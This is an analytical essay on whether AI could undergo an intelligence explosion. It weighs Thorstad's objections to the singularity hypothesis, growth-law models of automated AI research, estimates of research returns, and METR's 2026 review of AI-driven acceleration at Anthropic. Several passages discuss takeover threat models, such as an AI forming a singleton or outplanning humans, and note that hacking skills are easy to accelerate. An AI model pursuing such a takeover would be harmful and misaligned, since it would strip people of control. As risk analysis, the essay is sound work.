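The most original of Thorstad's five reasons is his claim that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and if intelligence grew in proportion to it, an advocate of the singularity hypothesis could extend the trend. Thorstad's main evidence is a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five tasks that depend on heavy computation: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each task, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance.

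Thorstad also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He thinks anyone who defends that claim should say what sort of intelligence could have grown so much, and why more of it would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI.

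This argument works well against simple extrapolation from hardware growth to intelligence growth. It is much less secure as a claim about how fast intelligence itself grows, because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are the clearest example. The Elo system predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and that a player rated 800 points above will score a hundred. A program that gains 400 Elo points every ten years is therefore improving linearly in Elo points and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and no further fact about chess makes either of these the real rate of improvement.

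A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion raised the same problem, with two of the same tasks, years before Thorstad's paper. A computer twice as powerful as another might be twice as smart, because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time. Or it might be smarter by some constant, because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead, or predict the folding of a protein with a fixed number of extra components. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, likewise thought Chalmers had left open what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

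Thorstad anticipates part of this. He invites critics who think his measures track intelligence badly to supply others that show consistent exponential increase, and he says nobody has. But any measure can show exponential increase if we are free to choose the units, so meeting this challenge would be too easy to prove much. Without that freedom, some measures can't show it at all. In a footnote, he suggests that one might measure intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, perhaps using a set of puzzles called ARC, but a percentage score on those puzzles can't exceed 100, however capable the systems become.

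The problem affects his opponents at least as badly, since "a thousand times more intelligent", like "linear growth", has no meaning until someone fixes a scale. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant scale would be how much AI research a system gets done. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so on that scale some of the gain is proportional to hardware even if no single copy becomes smarter. The commenter who cited Roodman argues along these lines in response to Kruus's summary, saying that AI might supply "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour" than humans do, whether or not any system is orders of magnitude smarter than a human. Chess ratings and weather forecasts are very little evidence of how much intellectual labour AI could supply.

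### Chalmers and the example of Turing

Good's argument leaves unstated an assumption about how quickly the gains shrink, which Chalmers (2010) tries to supply in *The Singularity*. His proportionality thesis, as Thorstad reports it, is that greater intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10% a generation, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations.

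Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis might be false, for instance if each generation gains only half as much as the one before. But he thinks the returns are more likely to grow than to shrink, and he supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Even among humans, a relatively small advantage in design ability seems to have enabled Turing to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important.

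Thorstad objects that this is a single observation. It might show that the thesis held at one moment, but Chalmers needs it to hold generation after generation, and people who doubt the singularity hypothesis don't deny that it held at some point. The moment is also about the most favourable one Chalmers could have picked, because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing when Turing was working.

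Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't invent the computer. Chalmers allows replacing "intelligence" with another term, so he could speak of design ability throughout. But the example would still fail, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's design of a computer is rather good evidence that the gap was large.

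These objections seem decisive against the example. They leave the proportionality thesis without support, which is all Thorstad claims, but they don't show that it is false. The thesis is also stronger than Chalmers needs, since gains could fall somewhat short of proportionality for a few dozen generations and still add up to AI well beyond the human level.

### Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom gives much more detail. In his model, the effort applied to improving a system is optimization power, which Thorstad explains as design effort weighted by its quality. The difficulty is recalcitrance, the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Write $I$ for intelligence, $O$ for optimization power and $R$ for recalcitrance:

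$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Bostrom then supposes that people outside the system contribute a constant effort $c$ and that the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence, so that $O = c + I$. He also supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, with $R = 1/I$. This gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

Before the system contributes anything to its own design, the equation is just $dI/dt = cI$, which is exponential growth. Bostrom sets the doubling time in this early period at 18 months, which fixes $c$. Now start the clock at the moment when $I = c$ and the system is doing as much of the work as everyone else together. With $t$ in months, the solution is

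$$I(t) = c\,\frac{2^{t/18}}{2 - 2^{t/18}}$$

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, when $2^{t/18}$ reaches 4/3. It goes to infinity at exactly 18 months, when $2^{t/18}$ reaches 2 and the denominator becomes zero. The thousandfold gain comes less than a day before that.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. Benthall works through two alternatives. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes nearly linear over time. In the table below, all three versions start at $I = c$ with the same growth rate.

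| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in every case, so an observer who had seen only that doubling would have trouble telling whether an explosion or two thousand years of slow progress would follow.

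Thorstad finds five suggestions in the relevant chapter for why Bostrom expects low recalcitrance, and thinks that none of them helps much. Three are plausible but modest. If the first human-level AI is a computer emulation of a human brain, engineers will quickly find ways to simplify it. An AI could also absorb a huge body of knowledge, such as the Library of Congress, or run on more or faster hardware. All of this might happen without producing superintelligence, and humanity already has the Library of Congress. In the other two, a single software insight takes AI to superintelligence, or AI reaches a point where its general reasoning lets it improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

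Some readers of Bostrom's book who took AI risk seriously were also unimpressed. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* reading group asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. Language models have since developed in roughly that order, taking in enormous amounts of text while still far below human ability at most things. An AI that reaches the human level this way will already have much of the gain from reading.

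Bostrom appeals to history to support the formula $R = 1/I$. He supposes that the capacity of computer systems has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, and that people achieved this with roughly constant effort. If constant effort produces gains that grow in proportion to $I$, the effort needed for each extra unit must have been falling as $1/I$. The mathematics is correct, but Thorstad disputes both historical assumptions. The doubling was in hardware, and intelligence hasn't kept pace. The effort wasn't constant either, because keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model wouldn't even give exponential growth.

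The two corrections differ greatly in size. Moore's law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, an increase of about three million times. If research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, the effort needed for each *doubling* also rose eighteenfold, but the effort needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional unit, so hardware recalcitrance fell by that factor, only slightly more slowly than he assumed. With this slower fall, his model reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

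The dispute with Bostrom therefore depends on the other correction, about whether intelligence grows with hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then an eighteenfold rise in effort per doubling is also an eighteenfold rise in recalcitrance, and Thorstad's conclusion follows. If a system's contribution to research grows in proportion to its hardware, something close to Bostrom's model still holds. Bostrom hasn't shown that contributions grow this way, and it would be odd to think that today's chips contribute 33 million times as much to AI research as those of 1972. But Thorstad's evidence against proportional growth consists of chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures, whose scales weren't designed to measure research.

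### How much growth a risk argument needs

On the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, Thorstad complained that people had begun to defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI improves to roughly the human level, without accelerating growth or a gap of several orders of magnitude between AI and humans. He regards this as an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and accuses its defenders of backing away from what they used to say. He says they cite no one for the definition because until very recently everybody agreed on the strong version.

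Thorstad is right that his version is a fair reading of Good, Bostrom and the 2012 volume from which he takes its form, though agreement wasn't quite universal. Chalmers's reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. This definition requires speed and a large gap, but it doesn't require accelerating growth or a thousandfold gap. It is stronger than the view Thorstad complains about and weaker than the one he attacks in his paper.

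A commenter on Kruus's summary asked Thorstad why an explosion would need to be "sustained" for longer than a few days. Thorstad answered that a discontinuity in history requires it. He pointed again to world population, where the result of accelerating growth was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. An argument could assume one or two sudden leaps instead of sustained growth, but he thinks it would be harder to defend, and it would no longer rely on recursive self-improvement. The commenter replied that the discontinuity comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

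For estimating risk, the commenter's argument is stronger. In Bostrom's model, the first tenfold gain takes 15.5 of the 18 months. If growth then hit a physical limit and stopped, the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it would be false, because AI would never get several orders of magnitude ahead. But the project that led at the start would still have multiplied its system's intelligence by ten in little more than a year, and rivals and regulators would have had hardly any more time to react than in a full explosion. The classic argument doesn't require a thousandfold gain, though whether a tenfold gain would be enough to overpower humanity is a separate question.

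Thorstad's reasons for doubt are also weaker against the smaller claim. He concedes that diminishing research productivity may not severely threaten progress that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. It becomes serious when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, and physical limits likewise become serious over many rounds. His doubts still apply to the smaller claim, though. If recalcitrance is constant or rising, even a tenfold gain takes four to sixteen years, and he can fairly ask why anyone should expect recalcitrance to fall.

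### What follows for existential risk

Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he chose the singularity hypothesis because two excellent philosophers had defended it in enough detail for him to answer, not because it was the most popular argument for existential risk. He thought it was already losing favour when he wrote the paper, while arguments that did not involve an intelligence explosion, and the data behind them, were improving.

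Thorstad generally commends these other arguments but says they face three hurdles that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's didn't. First, if powerful AI emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to learn, so it is harder to explain how AI would form a singleton. Second, if AI is also less powerful than Bostrom imagined, the arguments must show that it could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thorstad stresses that this is a demanding requirement, because many people now think that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that an AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons is therefore not enough. Third, if the danger is further away, it is harder to explain why people should act today. Safety techniques designed for the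 rule-based expert systems of the past would be largely irrelevant to present AI, and present techniques may be just as irrelevant to future systems. Later generations will also know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

When a forum reader objected that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence could apply to AI that never improves itself, Thorstad answered that he hadn't denied it, and that arguments from those two premises alone are separate arguments. He wrote that one can accept that they are harder to make without the singularity hypothesis and take no position on whether somebody can make them. So the paper doesn't show that they can't be made. In terms of the formula for dependence, Thorstad argues that $P(S)$ is low and gives reasons to worry about the support for $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$, but he never estimates the latter. Ben, whose estimate of the risk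 falls only from 10% to 9% without an explosion, could accept the whole case against the growth assumptions and hardly change his estimate.

The hurdles also differ in how they would affect an estimate. The need to explain a singleton affects only arguments in which one system takes over, and the later versions by Christiano, Grace and others don't require that. The question of power is more serious because it applies to every argument for catastrophe. But slow growth doesn't imply weak AI, since a system that takes thirty years to go far beyond us ends up just as capable as one that takes a month. The point about urgency affects only when to spend money preventing catastrophe, not how probable catastrophe is. It also assumes that without an intelligence explosion the danger must be distant. Human-level AI could arrive soon and then improve slowly, in which case people would have to start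 work on the problem now.

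## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in models of AI research

Thorstad's two remaining reasons for doubt are that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Economists have modeled both effects, and in the last few years some have used these models to study what happens when AI systems do AI research. In these models, an intelligence explosion can happen even if ideas become harder to find. Whether it does depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well, and many estimates of the most important one are close to the threshold for an explosion.

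### Harder ideas and steady growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort. Across the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort was rising while research productivity was falling. Thorstad used their best-known example, the eighteenfold rise in research effort behind Moore's law, to argue against Bostrom's growth model.

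The finding is strong evidence that a fixed number of researchers would not sustain exponential progress. But chip density kept doubling, because the industry added researchers fast enough to offset their falling productivity. For an intelligence explosion, AI would have to do the same for itself. Each improvement would have to add enough research labour to find the next one, which will be harder to find.

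Measured in doublings, the figures for Moore's law look rather favourable to an explosion. The eighteenfold rise in effort is only about 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. The industry had to find its researchers elsewhere, but if denser chips had supplied them in proportion to density, it would have had far more than it needed to keep up the pace.

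### A growth law for AI software

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. The usual growth law, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b} L^k$$

Here $b$ describes how fast ideas get harder to find, and $k$ describes the returns to parallel effort. If $k = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect $k$ to be less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

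With a fixed number of researchers and $b = 0.5$, each doubling of the software level takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes almost 23 years. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing, much as Thorstad expects.

Now suppose that AI does all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes this assumption for the case of full automation. In suitable units, the law becomes

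$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b+k}$$

The growth rate rises over time exactly when $k$ is greater than $b$, that is, when $r = k/b$ is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns parameter, is the number of doublings of AI software level produced by one doubling of cumulative research effort. If $r = 1.2$, doubling the effort multiplies the software level, and so the AI workforce, by 2.3, which is more than the next doubling of effort requires. If $r = 0.8$, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.7, and progress slows down.

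Take $b = 0.5$ again and let the first doubling last a year.

| | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter $r$ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.07 times as long |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| In the long run | infinite after 15 years | ever slower growth |

The two cases differ greatly in the long run, but by less than a factor of two over the first thousandfold gain. This gain is in how many AI researchers the same chips can run, not in how intelligent each one is. The length of the first doubling matters more. If it takes a month, the software level rises a thousandfold within 14 months even when $r$ is 0.8. An $r$ a little below 1 should therefore only slightly reassure someone who worries about losing the time to correct mistakes.

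The law also addresses part of Thorstad's complaint that one can always assume enough growth to overcome diminishing returns. Researchers don't have to assume a value of $r$, because they can try to measure the two growth rates it depends on.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

During steady growth, $r$ equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated it in 2024 from the history of computer chess. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated it from several areas of software, Davidson and Thomas Houlden from computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill separately from computer vision and language models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these estimates with his own, which is based mainly on how fast the computation needed to run a model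 at a given level of performance has fallen.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
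| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The agreement among the estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears, because several share authors and Davidson's work draws heavily on Epoch's estimates.

The estimates are so uncertain partly because people disagree about how fast AI software has improved. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list several figures for algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. One study finds that it triples every year, another that it grows tenfold, and a third that it grows by a factor of only 1.5 for small models. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, these figures give values for $r$ of 1, 2.1 and 0.37, so whether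 one predicts an explosion or a fizzle can depend on which study one uses.

A more basic problem is that the growth law treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and he finds this implausible. In his own model, AI can perform some research tasks but can't perform others at all, however many copies are running.

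### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Suppose AI can't speed up a tenth of the work in a research project, such as waiting for a decision that only a person can make. If AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the whole project runs about nine times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the project would run only ten times faster. Such a bottleneck caps the speed of research but doesn't halt progress. Once research reaches the cap, rising difficulty slows progress again, because no additional labour offsets it.

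If research could run at no more than ten times its present speed, the singularity hypothesis would probably be false, because growth could not keep accelerating. But what now takes a decade of research could still be done in a year.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who founded this part of the economic literature, emphasise that explosive growth requires full automation. If some essential tasks stay slow while others speed up, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total effort and eventually limit the overall rate of progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It seems to give Thorstad a strong argument, because it's easy to think of a part of AI research that humans might keep doing for a long time.

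Tadepalli finds that the condition is too strict. In his model, AI never takes over the last task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the cap keeps rising. The cap also depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. If humans must do a tenth of the tasks, the cap is ten with no substitution and about 370 with Tadepalli's baseline of moderate substitution.

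An explosion in this model requires AI to take over human tasks quickly and AI software to become efficient enough to supply more labour for the tasks it has already taken over. Humans remain the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power has to cover more tasks if only automation advances.

Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. Extrapolating from 96 tasks to all of AI research is a large step. The estimate also assumes that research tasks are difficult for AI because they are long, but some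 short decisions, such as which idea to pursue, may be hard to automate.

On Tadepalli's central figures, automation is 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, but efficiency progress is only 1.07 times as fast. When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the ranges come from noisy historical data. The result also depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, with an explosion in none of the slowest fifth of draws and 85% of the fastest fifth.

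If this model is roughly right, Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find is stronger than his argument about human bottlenecks. The model supports neither his very low prior for an explosion nor the view that an explosion is the default. Its condition for an explosion concerns only whether growth accelerates, so software could meet it and still reach a physical limit before AI became orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans.

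### Experiments and computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out another possible bottleneck, the large amount of computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

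How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, usually written $\sigma$. It measures how easily more of one can replace the other. Careful thinkers can sometimes design a better experiment instead of running ten bad ones, so some substitution must be possible. Suppose that labour and compute each account for half of research spending at the start, and write $C$ for compute. A standard formula for the resulting research effort, with both inputs starting at 1, is

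$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If compute stays fixed and labour becomes unlimited, research effort rises to at most $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times its starting level when $\sigma$ is below 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible gain from extra labour |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | almost none |
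| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion. In their alternative model, researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the best current systems, which keep growing. The elasticity is then near zero, so extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The data are poor, particularly on wages and on how much compute the companies use for research. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive.

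Eth and Davidson had already answered the general objection a few months earlier. They argue that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI researchers could run more and more experiments on the same chips. This is a good reply if a useful experiment only has to reach a fixed level of performance, because software progress reduces the compute needed to reach that level every year. It fails if a useful experiment has to be as large as the chips allow. A company with enough compute for ten experiments of that size can still run only ten after its algorithms improve, although each one will produce a better model.

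Their reply and the alternative model therefore differ on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Research on past algorithms gives the sceptics some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms have improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models, compared with 1.5 times for small ones. In other words, some of the best discoveries have helped only at large scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, new algorithms would no longer improve efficiency if training compute stopped growing.

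But the pattern may only reflect what people were looking for. Companies with rapidly growing supplies of chips had every reason to search for algorithms that do well at large scale, and little reason to search for ones that work with fewer chips. A company with abundant AI labour and scarce chips would search differently. Nobody yet knows what it would find, so for now Tadepalli's 49% is best read as a figure for a world in which experiments aren't the main constraint.

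The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In principle, this economic feedback loop could sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not. It takes longer because companies have to build factories and power stations, so it fits a takeoff over years better than one over weeks.

### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

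All these estimates describe a future in which AI does most or all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up with no more researchers or chips. In their model, this requires that the product of three quantities be greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve in response to research effort
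- how much research effort increases in response to better AI
- how much AI improves in response to better algorithms

They estimate that 1% more research effort improves algorithms by about 1%, because both seem to have been tripling every year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on the index. From past models, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research output by at least 15%.

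The best available estimate is that engineers become about 9% more productive for each point a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later said that Claude made them four times as productive. The 9% comes from spreading that fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points, with compounding.

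Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and other surveys suggest the same. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI rapidly became more useful to researchers, so the latest point may have been worth much more. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

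Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. A loop that needs to double in strength could sustain itself after a few generations of models, but one that needs to become ten times stronger might never do so.

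A loop can also make a large difference without sustaining itself. If it has 60% of the required strength, as 9% out of 15% implies, each unit of progress from other sources leads to another 0.6 units, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. Progress would eventually run about two and a half times as fast as it would without the loop, but it would not explode. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point with a number like the one in Yudkowsky's reactor example. Improvements compound when the number is above 1, but progress can be fast when it is below 1, and it can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

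AI working without human help seemed to contribute much less. METR tested this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 improvements. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI working alone to a robot that picks all the apples below a certain height. A new robot produces a burst of progress, which ends when it has picked all the apples it can reach. Whether these bursts add up to an acceleration depends on how quickly better AI extends the robot's reach.

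An acceleration could also stay narrow. Companies can check within hours whether a change makes training cheaper, so AI can learn to find such changes. It is much harder to check whether an AI has good judgement about matters whose outcomes take years to see. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a general one. A narrow acceleration would satisfy the growth equations, but it would support the classic argument less, because that argument requires an AI that can outplan its human opponents in the outside world. It could still be dangerous, since hacking is also easy to check, and an AI built to do research might discover methods that improve its other abilities.

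### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic, which has set a threshold for AI research at the point where its models speed up progress enough to fit two years of it into one. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It invited METR to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, training data and interviews with staff.

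METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain.

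If AI accounts for four-fifths of the extra speed, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the company's threshold. But the uncertainty is far too large to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

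Outsiders also have to take much of the finding on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The redactions affect the 80% figure more than the doubling, because test scores can show that progress sped up but not why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025 than they did a year later.

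The assessment is still a change from the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was very low, partly because there was no public sign that the model had automated any key area. By October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. The gap between them and a company-wide doubling shows why, since an engineer who writes code twelve times as fast still has to wait for experiments and for other people.

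The doubling is close to what Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply for a loop too weak to sustain itself. The agreement may be a coincidence, since their figures describe a long-run effect and METR measured a single year. Humans also still run the process. METR found that AI mostly works as an assistant. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports.

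One year at a doubled pace is too short to tell whether an explosion or a levelling-off will follow, as with the first doubling in Bostrom's model. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the following twelve months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

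## Capability growth from scaling, without self-improvement

AI could reach human level within a few decades even if AI systems never did any AI research. This would require companies to keep buying more computing power and human researchers to keep finding better algorithms. Someone who thinks human-level AI is dangerous would then have reason to worry even if the singularity hypothesis is false. The argument needs a forecast of when there will be enough computing power, and some reason to think that enough computing power will produce human-level abilities.

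### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative model, which she pictured as AI that could do almost anything a remote human worker can, including scientific research. She based the forecast on estimates of how much computation the training would take and how fast the amount developers could afford was growing.

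Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would take, so Cotra based her guesses, or anchors, on biology. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, describes the main ones. The central anchors start from the computing capacity of a human brain, with different versions for AI that has to plan over seconds or over years. The most extreme anchor adds up the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

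Write $w_i$ for the weight on an anchor, $R_i$ for the uncertain amount of computation it implies, and $E(y)$ for the amount a developer can afford in year $y$, adjusted for better algorithms. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year $y$ is then

$$P(y) = \sum_i w_i\,P\big(R_i \le E(y)\big), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 0.9$$

The probability rises as $E(y)$ exceeds more of the anchors. Cotra's median was about 2050. The calculation does not include an intelligence explosion, because $E(y)$ depends only on trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.

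### How one growth rate moved the dates

Cotra's forecast turned out to depend more on growth rates than on the biology. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about $10^{23}$ calculations to train, and the retrospective estimates that about twelve more orders of magnitude were needed. Cotra expected effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox later checked this against Epoch AI's data and found that it grew 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold growth from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the rate Cotra expected and less than twelve at the rate Crox found.

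Most of the error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year. Her main evidence was a study of image classification in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. This was reasonable, but later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easier ones. Cotra had said this was the part of her forecasting model she had researched least.

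Her own forecasts have changed a lot. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year, and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

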